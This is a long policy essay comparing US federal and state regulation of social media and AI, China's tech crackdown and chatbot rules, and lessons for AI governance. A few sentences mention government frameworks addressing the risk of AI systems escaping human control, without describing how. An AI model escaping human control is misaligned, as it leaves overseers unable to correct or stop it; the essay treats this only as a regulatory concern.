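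These cases help explain why companies could tolerate a federal floor. NetChoice could still challenge stricter state laws, as well as the federal law itself. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) reports that NetChoice called the June version an improvement on the Senate's "disastrous censorship regime" but still unconstitutional.

Section 230 and the First Amendment give AI companies a weaker defense against state laws than they give social media companies. Section 230 may not cover what a chatbot writes. The First Amendment may help against a law that forces a developer to publish information, and Trump's order directed the Commerce Department to look for such laws. The First Amendment is less obviously useful against a rule that requires a company to test whether its model can help with cyberattacks. An AI company that wants to avoid such rules in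 several states therefore has more to gain than a social media company from Congress overriding state law.

Social media companies could challenge state laws in court, which made a federal limit on those laws less urgent for them. They still had good reason to want one, because each lawsuit takes years and can fail.

### Parents, Republican officials and the need for votes

Parents whose children had died after being harmed online were unusually persuasive defenders of state social media laws. They brought photographs of their children to the committee's meeting in March 2026. Republican attorneys general, many of whom were already suing the companies, also opposed preemption, which made the opposition harder to dismiss as partisan.

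The fast-track procedure also gave Democrats leverage, because House Republicans could not reach the required two-thirds majority without them. Democrats had opposed the March version largely because it overrode too many state laws. Guthrie could have sought a simple majority under the usual procedure, but he would then have needed nearly all House Republicans to support a bill that Republican attorneys general were attacking.

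Attorneys general have also defended state AI laws. Forty of them opposed a proposed moratorium on those laws in 2025, the same number that opposed the House version of KOSA nine months later. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) reported that 23 states asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate AI and warned of risks to national security. The attorneys general's support helps explain why Congress has not overridden either kind of state law, but it doesn't explain why the White House attacked only the AI laws.

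Congress has been reluctant to override states even when neither children nor China was the main issue. In 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a general privacy bill that would have displaced much of California's privacy law. Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, objected that the bill would weaken protections in California, her home state, and the full House never voted on it.

### AI laws came earlier in the industry's life

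Most state laws on children's social media accounts came after the large platforms had spent more than a decade developing their products and increasing their profits. But states began to regulate frontier AI while developers were still working out what to build. An AI company could reasonably fear that 50 legislatures would settle the rules too soon, or that one strict state would discourage investment.

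A state rule on how a company builds a model can also affect people in other states. Instagram can turn off notifications at night for teenagers in one state and leave them on elsewhere, but OpenAI trains a model once for the whole country, so a California rule about training affects users in Texas. This is a reason for Congress to set the rules on development, and it would hold even if the United States had no rival. The Obernolte–Trahan draft followed this logic by preempting state laws on development but not on use.

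The attorneys general drew the opposite conclusion from rapid change. In their letter on the KIDS Act, they called it "too soon to shut down the 'laboratories of democracy,'" because states can respond to a new danger faster than Congress can. A mistaken national rule is also harder to correct if no state may try another approach. Both sides' arguments depend on how often Congress would update a national standard. A standard updated every year could be better than 50 state laws, but Congress has seldom revised its internet laws that quickly.

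### What the child-safety exception reveals

Trump's order told two White House advisers to propose a federal law overriding state AI laws. Under the text in the Federal Register, they could not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, AI computing and data centers, or state governments' own use of AI. This exception helps separate the effect of the technology a law regulates from the effect of the law's subject.

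California has AI laws on both sides of this line. SB 243, signed in October 2025, is on the protected side. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to follow a procedure when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. SB 53, the disclosure law for frontier developers, is on the exposed side. A company such as OpenAI could have to obey both. If the only problem with state laws were that they burden American companies in a race, there would be no obvious reason to protect SB 243 and leave SB 53 exposed.

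Rules for children's chatbots probably don't slow the training of the next model, as a supporter of the order could answer, but neither do Colorado's rules on hiring and lending, which the order criticized by name.

The exception for data centers fits the race claim even less well. A state that refuses to allow a data center can delay the training of new models, while a requirement to publish a document takes a developer little time. Yet the order left most state laws on data centers alone, apart from general reforms to permits. The exceptions make more sense as concessions to parents, local residents and state officials, whose opposition could have defeated the proposal in Congress.

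The protection for child safety laws applies only to the law that the two advisers were to propose. The sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such exception, so the task force could still sue over a law like SB 243, and a state could lose funding for having one.

Congress has also treated AI laws about children much as it has treated social media laws about children. The KIDS Act, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), includes a section on AI chatbots, and its protection for stricter state laws covers both chatbots and social media. Birnbaum reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (2026) that the package the Senate committee approved in August would require AI companies to offer family accounts through which parents could manage children's use of chatbots.

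This suggests that the subject of a law has mattered more than whether it regulates AI. But the comparison cannot rule out that the race claim has affected laws about building frontier models, because states have no equivalent social media laws. States can regulate how Instagram treats teenagers, but none has tried to stop Meta from developing a recommendation system on the grounds that the system itself might be dangerous.

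### Child safety as a bargaining chip

In 2026, supporters of AI preemption tried to use the popularity of child-safety rules to get it through Congress. Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium, worked with the White House on a package that would combine the Senate's KOSA with an override of some state AI laws. The House had left AI preemption out of the KIDS Act. According to *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), House negotiators expected White House support for their compromise, possibly in return for backing AI preemption later.

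Such a trade would let a senator vote to protect children and to override state AI laws in the same bill. Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's main Democratic sponsor, warned against letting the White House form "an alliance with Big Tech." Democrats who support KOSA would face a difficult choice if a package kept the duty of care and left states free to pass stricter child-safety laws, but stopped them from regulating how companies develop frontier models.

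## China's platform crackdown and its AI rules

Americans who warn that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China rarely mention how much China regulates. Between 2020 and 2022, its government disciplined its largest internet companies faster than any Western regulator could have. Since August 2023, it has also required safety assessments of many chatbots before their public release. Beijing softened its approach in 2023, but a weak economy explains the change at least as well as rivalry with the United States.

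### The campaign against the platforms

Chinese regulators had long been lenient toward internet companies, rarely reviewing their mergers and imposing only light penalties. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) attributes this leniency to officials closely following the preferences of the country's leaders, who wanted innovation.

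The leniency ended in November 2020. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payments app Alipay, was days away from raising more than $34 billion in the largest share sale in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had just criticized financial regulators in a speech. On November 2, four regulators published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Banks had supplied nearly all the money for Ant's joint loans. The next day the authorities halted the listing, and about a week later the antitrust agency published draft guidelines for online platforms.

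In April 2021 the agency fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants not to sell on competing sites. That June the ride-hailing company Didi raised $4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange. Two days after trading began, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity investigation, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, mainly for collecting and handling personal data illegally.

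Other measures applied to whole industries. In July 2021 the government barred companies that tutor children in school subjects from making a profit. From that September it allowed under-18s to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. China adopted the gaming limit without a vote in its legislature, and the US Congress has never come close to passing a similar rule.

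The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Companies had to let users turn off personalized recommendations and to register any algorithm that could influence public opinion. They also had to spread "positive energy," the Communist Party's term for uplifting content. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan consider that requirement too vague to enforce. But they note that the register gave officials experience with companies' systems, and the CAC later adapted it for chatbots.

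### How the campaign worked and what it cost

Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they watch for signs of what those superiors want. According to Zhang, officials across the bureaucracy took the two drafts of November 2020 as a sign that the leadership now wanted action against large technology companies. Regulators of banking, competition, data and education responded with their own measures, and the campaign spread from finance to online shopping, ride-hailing and tutoring. Courts were unlikely to stop them, because Chinese judges also answer to the Party.

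This system can act within days, whereas the American states that sued Meta in 2023 waited years for a settlement. It can also go too far, because officials risk less by acting too harshly during a campaign than by seeming reluctant.

China's large technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. That figure overstates the campaign's cost, because share prices also reflected pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and fears that American exchanges would delist Chinese companies. The effect on investment is harder to isolate. Zhang concludes that erratic policy discouraged people from investing in consumer technology or starting companies in it. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was still falling in early 2025, down almost 50 percent from a year before, but Singer and Sheehan attribute this to slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty as well as regulation.

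The crackdown undercuts the national-champion argument Facebook was making at the time, because Beijing was willing to weaken the same Chinese tech giants Facebook warned about.

Competition with the United States may even have encouraged the crackdown. Abiri cites an earlier article in which Zhang argued that China used the campaign to push its big companies toward "core technologies" such as AI and driverless cars. If so, Chinese leaders were willing to punish the makers of shopping apps because they saw little strategic value in those products. American officials make a similar distinction between social media and frontier AI.

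### The easing of 2023

By the end of 2022, the campaign had become too damaging to the economy to continue. Singer and Sheehan put economic growth that year at 3.1 percent, among the lowest rates in at least four decades. Protests against pandemic lockdowns broke out in several cities in November. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

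In January 2023 the authorities let Didi sign up new users again. That July they fined Ant about $1 billion, which investors took as the end of the campaign. In September the CAC proposed exempting most businesses from security reviews when they send data abroad. The government also began requiring officials to consider how new rules would affect the economy and business confidence. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, gained influence as the CAC lost it.

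### Deepfakes and the first chatbot rules

China adopted its rules on "deep synthesis," its term for deepfakes and similar media, on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules, which took effect in January 2023, require companies to label synthetic media and verify users' real names. Services that could shape public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the CAC, as under the rules for recommendation algorithms.

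The CAC published a draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023. It would have made companies guarantee that their training data and models' answers were true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can do. Chinese legal scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes to the draft. Baidu had released its chatbot Ernie Bot a month earlier, to invited users only, and it quietly lobbied for less strict rules.

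The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came out in July and took effect on August 15. Seven agencies issued it, with the NDRC listed second after the CAC. The table compares the two versions, based mainly on Zhang's reading.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal business use | No clear exemption | Exempt if the public cannot use the service |
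| Accuracy of answers and training data | The company must ensure it | The company must take reasonable steps toward it |
| A model that produces banned content | Retraining within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban |
| Users who misuse the service | Suspension or termination, even for unethical but legal acts | Warnings or limits also allowed, and only for illegal acts |
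| "Core socialist values" | Required | Required |

The first change matters most for a race to build better models. A company can train a model, experiment with it and use it internally without the CAC's permission. It needs an assessment only when it offers the public a service that could influence opinion, though most general chatbots fit that description.

Under a technical standard published in early 2024, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of questions on a list of forbidden subjects, but no more than 5 percent of questions on a list of permitted ones. The 5 percent limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything about politics.

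Officials also began approving models faster after Baidu's long wait. By January 2024 they had approved more than 40, although Baidu's founder said Chinese developers had introduced 238. Lawyers told Zhang that many companies now only had to register their assessments with a local office. The CAC recorded 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

### The law that never arrived

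The State Council put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model draft that August. The government then delayed the law and kept adding rules for particular uses. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how rules for driverless cars and financial AI began as local pilot projects and later became national standards. This method lets officials correct a mistake in one city, but companies have to keep track of many separate rules.

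Rules that took effect in September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry visible labels, such as a notice on a video, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The hidden labels can help a platform identify the material after someone crops out the notice. The rules don't add an approval requirement before release.

In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from January 2026. The amendments raised the maximum fines for serious security failures and added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. It sets out what the government should promote and supervise, so it does not by itself require developers to test a model before release.

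The comprehensive law is back on the agenda. In July 2026 the NDRC promised to speed it up, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), and it repeated the promise on November 3. After the second announcement, the business publication Caixin (2026) reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI. Officials said they also wanted safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle.

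### Human-like chatbots and stricter enforcement in 2026

China's newest major regulation is a draft covering chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The CAC published it in the last days of 2025. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) described it as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, from controlling information to preventing addiction and psychological harm. It was unclear whether the draft applied only to AI companions or to nearly every chatbot. In *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), Mayer Brown interpreted it as including personalized virtual assistants.

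The final measures, issued on April 10, 2026 and in force since July 15, are narrower. They apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide "ongoing emotional interaction." Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists exclusions including customer service, work assistants, education and answering factual questions. Most commercial uses that Beijing wants to encourage therefore fall outside the rules. Officials called their approach "prudent and inclusive," according to MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026).

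The rules are demanding within that scope. A company must assess its service's safety and report to the provincial office of the CAC before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. It may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other human-like services. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

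The highest fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for a violation that endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, while California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million. But Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, and app stores must refuse to list a companion app that has not completed its assessment. Companies therefore have much more reason to fear losing their users than paying the fine.

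Another set of measures, from March 2026, comes closer to regulating research. Organizations whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up ethics committees to review it. Outside experts must also review some high-risk work that affects people's behavior, emotions or health. A similar system already existed on paper when Zhang wrote in 2024, and she found that it relied heavily on institutions to police themselves.

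Enforcement has increased, mostly over labels. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to labeling and new rules for particular industries. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC penalized Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance apps that make videos and images, for labeling violations. The Chinese news site Sina (2026) reported that in November the National Data Administration proposed rules barring AI companies from violating privacy, trade secrets or copyright. According to its title, the draft is meant to improve data rules to "empower" AI innovation.

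### Zhang's and Sheehan's accounts of the easing

Zhang argues that outsiders are wrong to see China's AI rules as a restraint on the industry. She thinks that, apart from controlling information, the 2023 measures did little to protect the public and mainly signaled to investors and officials that the state wanted AI to grow. For example, they require companies to respect intellectual property but don't specify when training on someone's work infringes it. That November, a court also supported the industry by granting copyright in an image that a man had made with an AI model. The presiding judge said the ruling would encourage people to use AI creatively.

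In her account, the government is reluctant to regulate strictly because it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. American chip controls made it more reluctant. The economy needed help, and the harms AI had caused so far, such as fraud and job losses, did not threaten political stability. She expects the government to act forcefully once a danger becomes obvious, but fears that this could be too late if an accident involves advanced AI.

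Sheehan has studied Chinese AI regulation for years, including in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He and Singer describe a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control over companies when they think the country is technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel behind. In 2020 the leaders believed China had caught up in AI because its companies led the world in facial recognition. The release of ChatGPT, less than two months after Washington cut off China's access to the best chips, showed them that they were behind in a more important kind of AI.

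DeepSeek's R1 restored their confidence in January 2025, but the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan point out that confidence and the economy had previously moved together, so the cycle doesn't clearly predict what comes next. They saw early signs of tighter control. Officials in DeepSeek's home province reportedly screened investors before they could meet its leaders, and some employees gave up their passports.

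The two accounts overlap, but they differ on how rivalry with the United States affects regulation. Zhang treats the rivalry as a constant reason for leniency. In Singer and Sheehan's cycle, China is lenient when its leaders believe it is losing, so it might regulate more if they think it is doing well, even while the rivalry continues.

### Whether rivalry made Beijing gentler

The timing of the 2023 measures only partly supports the rivalry explanation. The CAC published its strict draft in April, six months after the American chip controls and more than four months after ChatGPT's release. If fear of falling behind were enough to make the rules lenient, the draft should already have been mild. It softened after other agencies, scholars and companies objected, while bad economic news was accumulating. Competition may have strengthened the objectors' case. Zhang Linghan, a prominent Chinese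 scholar of AI law, defended the softer version by saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, which is similar to American arguments about the AI race.

China also eased pressure on industries in which it was not racing other countries. Didi carries passengers in Chinese cities, and its return to the app stores did not help China catch up with OpenAI. A government worried only about AI could have favored its AI laboratories and kept up the pressure on ride-hailing and payments. Because China relaxed its treatment of all of them within about a year, the weak economy better explains the general change.

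Lessons from the crackdown probably contributed too. Officials had seen how quickly investors fled when several agencies acted at once, and the new economic reviews of regulations were meant to prevent a repeat. But the crackdown and the slump happened together, so it is hard to tell how much officials were applying those lessons and how much the slump forced them to act.

The AI industry was also young. Alipay had about a billion users when regulators stopped Ant's listing, while Chinese chatbots had almost none in early 2023. China had been just as lenient with its internet companies when they were small, and cracked down on them once they were rich and powerful. If this explains the leniency toward AI companies, it will end as they grow, whatever the United States does.

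Developments since 2025 also count against the idea that more rivalry always means fewer rules. The contest over chips has intensified, yet China has added rules on labels, ethics and companion chatbots and has enforced them more. For the most part, these rules barely affect the training of frontier models, so competition with the United States probably did help protect model development from strict regulation, although the general easing had mainly economic causes.

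More convincing evidence would separate AI from the rest of the economy. If China relaxed its AI rules while its economy was strong and soon after its laboratories had fallen further behind, rivalry would be the likely reason. China's leaders have not yet faced both conditions at once.

### The controls that stayed

Beijing has maintained its control over political content. The final 2023 measures kept the requirement to uphold "core socialist values," and the rules on companion chatbots repeat it. In February 2023 officials told Tencent and Ant not to offer ChatGPT through their apps, and that summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

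Under these controls, a company that trains a model on uncensored foreign text must do extra work to keep the model away from forbidden subjects. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* describes Chinese companies as trying to match OpenAI and Anthropic while obeying more regulations than they do. China accepted this disadvantage even when its leaders thought they were behind.

Singer and Sheehan suggest one reason the censors could relax a little. A chatbot's forbidden statement about Tiananmen Square reaches one person, while a social media post can reach millions. The Party therefore saw social media as the more dangerous technology and regulated it first and more harshly. American officials, by contrast, have treated frontier AI as the greater national security concern.

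Chinese officials have also paid more attention to the dangers that worry AI safety researchers. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers are preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. Government-backed safety frameworks in 2024 and 2025 discussed AI escaping human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), and officials are now writing rules to keep users in charge of what AI agents decide. A third framework, published in September 2026, covers agents and open-source models. The earlier frameworks were non-binding guidance.

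That month Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for China to quickly set up a system to prevent and control AI risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented this as a response to AI's growing importance in global technological competition. Chinese authorities have also begun to build a safety benchmark for large models, but the risks mentioned in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) are data leaks and false answers, which are much smaller dangers than a loss of control.

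### What China's rules mean for the race argument

In January 2025, David Sacks complained that Biden had burdened American companies with reporting rules without asking whether China would do the same. China had by then required security assessments of public chatbots for 17 months, so a similar American rule would not have left American companies competing with an unregulated rival.

A supporter of the race argument can answer that China's rules do not limit training and that its leaders can relax the rules whenever they choose. This is a good argument against US limits on training frontier models, because China has no equivalent limits, but a weaker one against a rule about testing before public release.

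Chinese companies may also have some legal advantages. Zhang thought in 2024 that lenient regulators and courts could help them in the short term, while American developers faced lawsuits over copyright and privacy. OpenAI made a similar point about copyright a year later. The draft data rules from November 2026 could reduce that advantage if officials adopt and enforce them.

Supporters of safety rules should be just as careful about citing China as a model. Chinese laboratories narrowed the gap with American ones while obeying pre-release rules, so such rules don't make progress impossible. But the rules may have slowed progress, since nobody knows how fast the laboratories would have advanced without them.

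The tests also differ. Singer told the New York Times that OpenAI and Alibaba face quite different legal duties before they release a model. California requires developers to plan for a model that escapes human control or causes many deaths, while China's rules concentrate on information and personal data. A chatbot can refuse every question about Tiananmen Square and still help someone make a biological weapon. A Chinese company's experience with testing for forbidden subjects is therefore almost no guide to whether testing a model for weapons risks is worth the delay.

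## Which lessons of social media regulation still apply

Critics of how the United States handled social media draw the lesson that governments should act early on AI, avoid broad immunity, open companies to outside scrutiny and let states experiment. They also expect the courts and campaigns about children to succeed where Congress fails. Supporters of light regulation conclude instead that American companies became dominant because the government left the internet alone. The claim that AI is a national security race weakens the critics' lessons mainly where following them would slow developers of frontier models, and most of those lessons would not slow them down.

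### Acting before an industry is entrenched

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in regulating new technology. At first a government can easily change how a technology develops but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

Social media shows the risk of waiting to regulate. A group of states sued Meta in 2023, 19 years after Facebook's launch. By 2025 Meta's annual profit was about $60 billion. In August 2026 a New Mexico court brought its penalties against the company to $942 million, and investors "seemed to shrug off" the news, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

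Acting early also risks targeting the wrong harm. In 2006, when MySpace was the leading social network, the House voted 410 to 15 to require schools and libraries that took certain federal subsidies to block children's access to such sites. The sponsors were worried about sexual predators. The bill died in the Senate, and it would have done nothing about feeds that keep teenagers awake at home. Early rules are therefore safer if they mainly produce information, as incident reporting requirements do.

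A company can be strong against foreign competitors and still be regulated by its own government. American drug companies sell all over the world, even though they need federal approval to sell a new drug at home. Supporters of the race argument might welcome an entrenched American AI industry because China would find it hard to displace, but the industry could have that advantage and still be subject to American regulation.

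The race claim weakens the case for early limits on training, which could delay American laboratories by months, but it is a poor objection to early reporting rules, which would probably delay the laboratories by days or weeks. Waiting may also be riskier than it was with social media, since a government that relies on a few AI companies for its defense will find them harder to regulate later.

### Broad immunity

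Congress passed Section 230 when online services were small, and in thirty years it has added only one significant exception. The law has no expiry date, so anyone who wants to change it has to win a majority in Congress against the opposition of companies that grew rich under it. If Congress had set the law to expire after ten years, the companies would have had to make the case for renewing it.

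The race claim only weakly supports giving AI companies similar protection from lawsuits. A company pays damages after someone has been hurt, so the possibility of a lawsuit doesn't stop it from training its next model. Fear of lawsuits could still make some developers hold models back, most likely small companies and developers that publish their models' weights and so can't control what people do with the copies.

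Section 230 also solved a problem created by the Prodigy ruling, which had punished a company for trying to remove bad posts. AI developers could face a similar problem if plaintiffs used their safety tests to prove they knew about a danger. Developers might then avoid testing. Congress could limit the use of such tests in lawsuits without shielding developers from liability for the harm itself.

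Broad immunity for AI would also go further than Section 230 does, because a chatbot company supplies the answer itself.

### The 1997 framework and the case for a light touch

Supporters of light regulation remember the 1990s as a success. Maginnis (2025), in *China races ahead on AI*, credited the Clinton administration's restraint with helping America "dominate the digital age" and saw Trump's order against state AI laws as a return to that approach. Senator Ted Cruz said in May 2025 that he would model an AI bill on what Congress and Clinton did in the early days of the internet.

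Clinton's policy appeared in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), which his adviser Ira Magaziner prepared. Where law was necessary, the framework called for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment." It opposed customs duties on products delivered online and preferred that companies write their own privacy codes. But it warned that the government would come under pressure to act if those codes failed, and Congress passed a children's privacy law the next year.

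The Clinton administration made a large exception to its hands-off approach to the internet for national security. Until January 2000, it restricted exports of strong encryption, which foreign governments and criminals could use to hide their messages. American software companies complained that foreign competitors would take the market. Someone who wanted to treat AI as Clinton treated the internet could therefore leave ordinary uses alone and still regulate the abilities that worry security agencies.

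*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), by the law professor Anupam Chander, makes the fullest case that law caused the American lead. Chander argues that American judges and legislators protected internet companies from liability for their users' posts and copyright violations, and imposed few privacy rules, while Europe and parts of Asia were stricter. The argument is plausible for companies that publish what users write. A site with millions of reviews can't investigate every complaint, so if a complaint made it liable for a review, it would probably delete any review that a business disliked.

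Research on Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), supports the broader idea that regulation can reduce innovation. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law led about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been useless or abusive, but the study suggests that a broad rule can discourage small developers from starting.

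The GDPR doesn't explain American dominance, because it took effect in 2018, long after Google and Facebook had won the European market. Europe had stricter privacy rules than the United States before then, but in 2000 it also gave online services a milder form of immunity. They were not liable for a user's illegal post if they didn't know about it, or if they removed it promptly once they did.

Anu Bradford, another law professor, argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe fell behind mainly for other reasons. European start-ups faced many national markets and languages, had less access to venture capital, and risked harsher treatment in bankruptcy. The United States was also better at attracting talented immigrants. China further complicates Chander's account. It held companies responsible for what users posted and still produced Tencent and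 Alibaba, although it protected them by blocking American competitors.

Section 230 probably helped companies such as YouTube and Yelp grow. It explains much less of the success of Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia, and little of the American lead in chips and cloud computing, which matters most for AI. Believing in the AI race gives someone more reason to want American companies to dominate, but it isn't evidence that light regulation would make them do so. Maginnis himself thinks Washington waited too long to deal with the internet's effects on privacy and competition, and he wants "clear federal guardrails" for AI.

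### Heritage's argument about trust

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a different argument five days after Trump signed his order. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) accepted that the United States is in a race but argued that a hands-off policy would help it lose.

Dorsey's reasoning starts from the adoption view, in which the country whose people use AI most wins. The American government has to persuade people to use AI because it can't order them to, as China's government can. People are slow to use what they don't trust, and in one survey 81 percent said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. Blocking state laws without replacing them would therefore slow adoption. Dorsey calls Section 230 an earlier example of the same mistake, and would let Congress override state laws only after it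 had passed federal standards.

The experience of social media weakens this argument, because many people distrusted Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal but kept using it. AI adoption has also grown without general federal rules. Dorsey cited Census data showing that about 10 percent of American businesses used AI, and a year later Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) put the share at a quarter. Part of the increase may come from a change in the survey's wording.

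Dorsey's comparison with China is also weak. She cites a finding that 83 percent of people in China think AI products do more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. If that is accurate, China has little need for coercion.

The argument is more convincing for hospitals and banks, which have reason to wait for standards because they can lose customers or face lawsuits over a model's mistakes. It wouldn't persuade someone who holds the first-to-build view, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner. Still, Dorsey shows that a person can oppose light regulation because they want to beat China.

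### Data access and outside audits

Outsiders have learned much of what they know about social media's harms from leaks and lawsuits. Frances Haugen had to copy Facebook's internal research, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The access that companies gave voluntarily proved unreliable. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading.

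According to the California Attorney General, Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states provides for an independent auditor to check that the company follows the terms. This scrutiny is narrower than what researchers want, because an auditor can confirm that a time limit functions without finding out whether it helps users sleep.

Framing AI as a national security race makes outside audits both more necessary and more dangerous. If only the developer has tested a model, officials can't judge whether it could help an attacker or whether the country is ahead. But an auditor who can copy a model's weights could leak them to China, and a detailed public report might teach criminals how to get around the model's safeguards.

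These dangers affect how an audit should work more than whether to have one. Auditors can query a model on the developer's computers without holding a copy, and they can share the most sensitive results only with the government. The backlash against the election-security programs is a reason not to have the same auditors judge political speech.

### State experiments

Congress can learn from state laws that failed in court. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) reports that courts ruled against social media laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia, partly because of their exemptions. Legislators had exempted sites for news, shopping or games, for example, and courts took these exemptions as evidence that the laws depended on what people were saying. The judge in the Georgia case observed that the exemptions covered everything from the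 Atlanta Journal-Constitution to Discord.

Kate Ruane, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Roll Call that the House responded to such rulings when it wrote the KIDS Act, which calls for "reasonable policies" from companies. Representative Gus Bilirakis said the committee was learning from the states, "because a law that gets struck down in court does not protect a child." If Congress had begun with a national law like Georgia's, the same mistake could have left the whole country without a law.

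China's AI policy is less centralized than opponents of state AI laws often suggest. Maginnis wrote that China "doesn't have 50 states arguing over rules," but Wu points out in *Techno-Federalism* that Chinese local governments have played a pivotal part in carrying out and experimenting with AI policy. China's leaders do, however, decide which local experiments to extend to the rest of the country. Congress could do the same with state laws, but it seldom has.

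The race claim weakens this lesson for rules on how companies build models, since one state's mistake could slow a developer everywhere. The lesson still applies to rules on how people use AI.

### Coalitions around children

Concern for children has united Republican and Democratic officials against social media companies, and it is now uniting them against AI companies. Character.AI's chatbots play fictional characters and sometimes present themselves as therapists. When the company went bankrupt, a group of state attorneys general intervened in the case. The Tennessee Attorney General explained that the company holds users' private conversations and disclosures about their mental health. The states also warned that companion chatbots can make people emotionally dependent.

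A race claim has little force against such a coalition, because protecting a 14-year-old from a chatbot barely affects how fast OpenAI can train its next model. Trump partly accepted this when his order on state AI laws excluded child safety from the federal override it proposed. Dorsey cites a poll in which 90 percent of respondents thought Congress should prioritize protecting children from chatbots over advancing and subsidizing the AI industry. The mention of subsidies probably made the second option less attractive, but the margin is very large.

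The coalition's weakness is its narrow reach. A law that makes chatbots remind children to take breaks does nothing to show whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Parents who campaigned for that law have no particular reason to campaign for one that requires tests for weapons risk.

### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that two juries ruled against social media companies on consecutive days in March 2026. On March 24, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health, which led to a $375 million penalty. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child.

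Kaley's lawyers got around Section 230 by suing over design features such as autoplay rather than posts. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta earns $6 million in profit in less than an hour, but thousands of people have filed similar lawsuits, and a thousand such awards would total $6 billion. In June the judge refused to order a new trial, and in July Meta and YouTube both appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

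In August the New Mexico judge added $567 million to the penalty and ordered Meta to reduce addictive features, improve its age checks and limit how its chatbots interact with children. The state had sued under a 1970 consumer protection law. Meta said it would appeal.

A larger judgment followed in a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation, which centered on Cambridge Analytica. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reported that a judge ordered the payment on October 21. The expected appeal may reduce or overturn it. Jurors counted more than 43 million violations because they accepted that Facebook had deceived everyone in the state, including people who didn't use it. Meta's lawyers had argued for no more than $3.4 billion.

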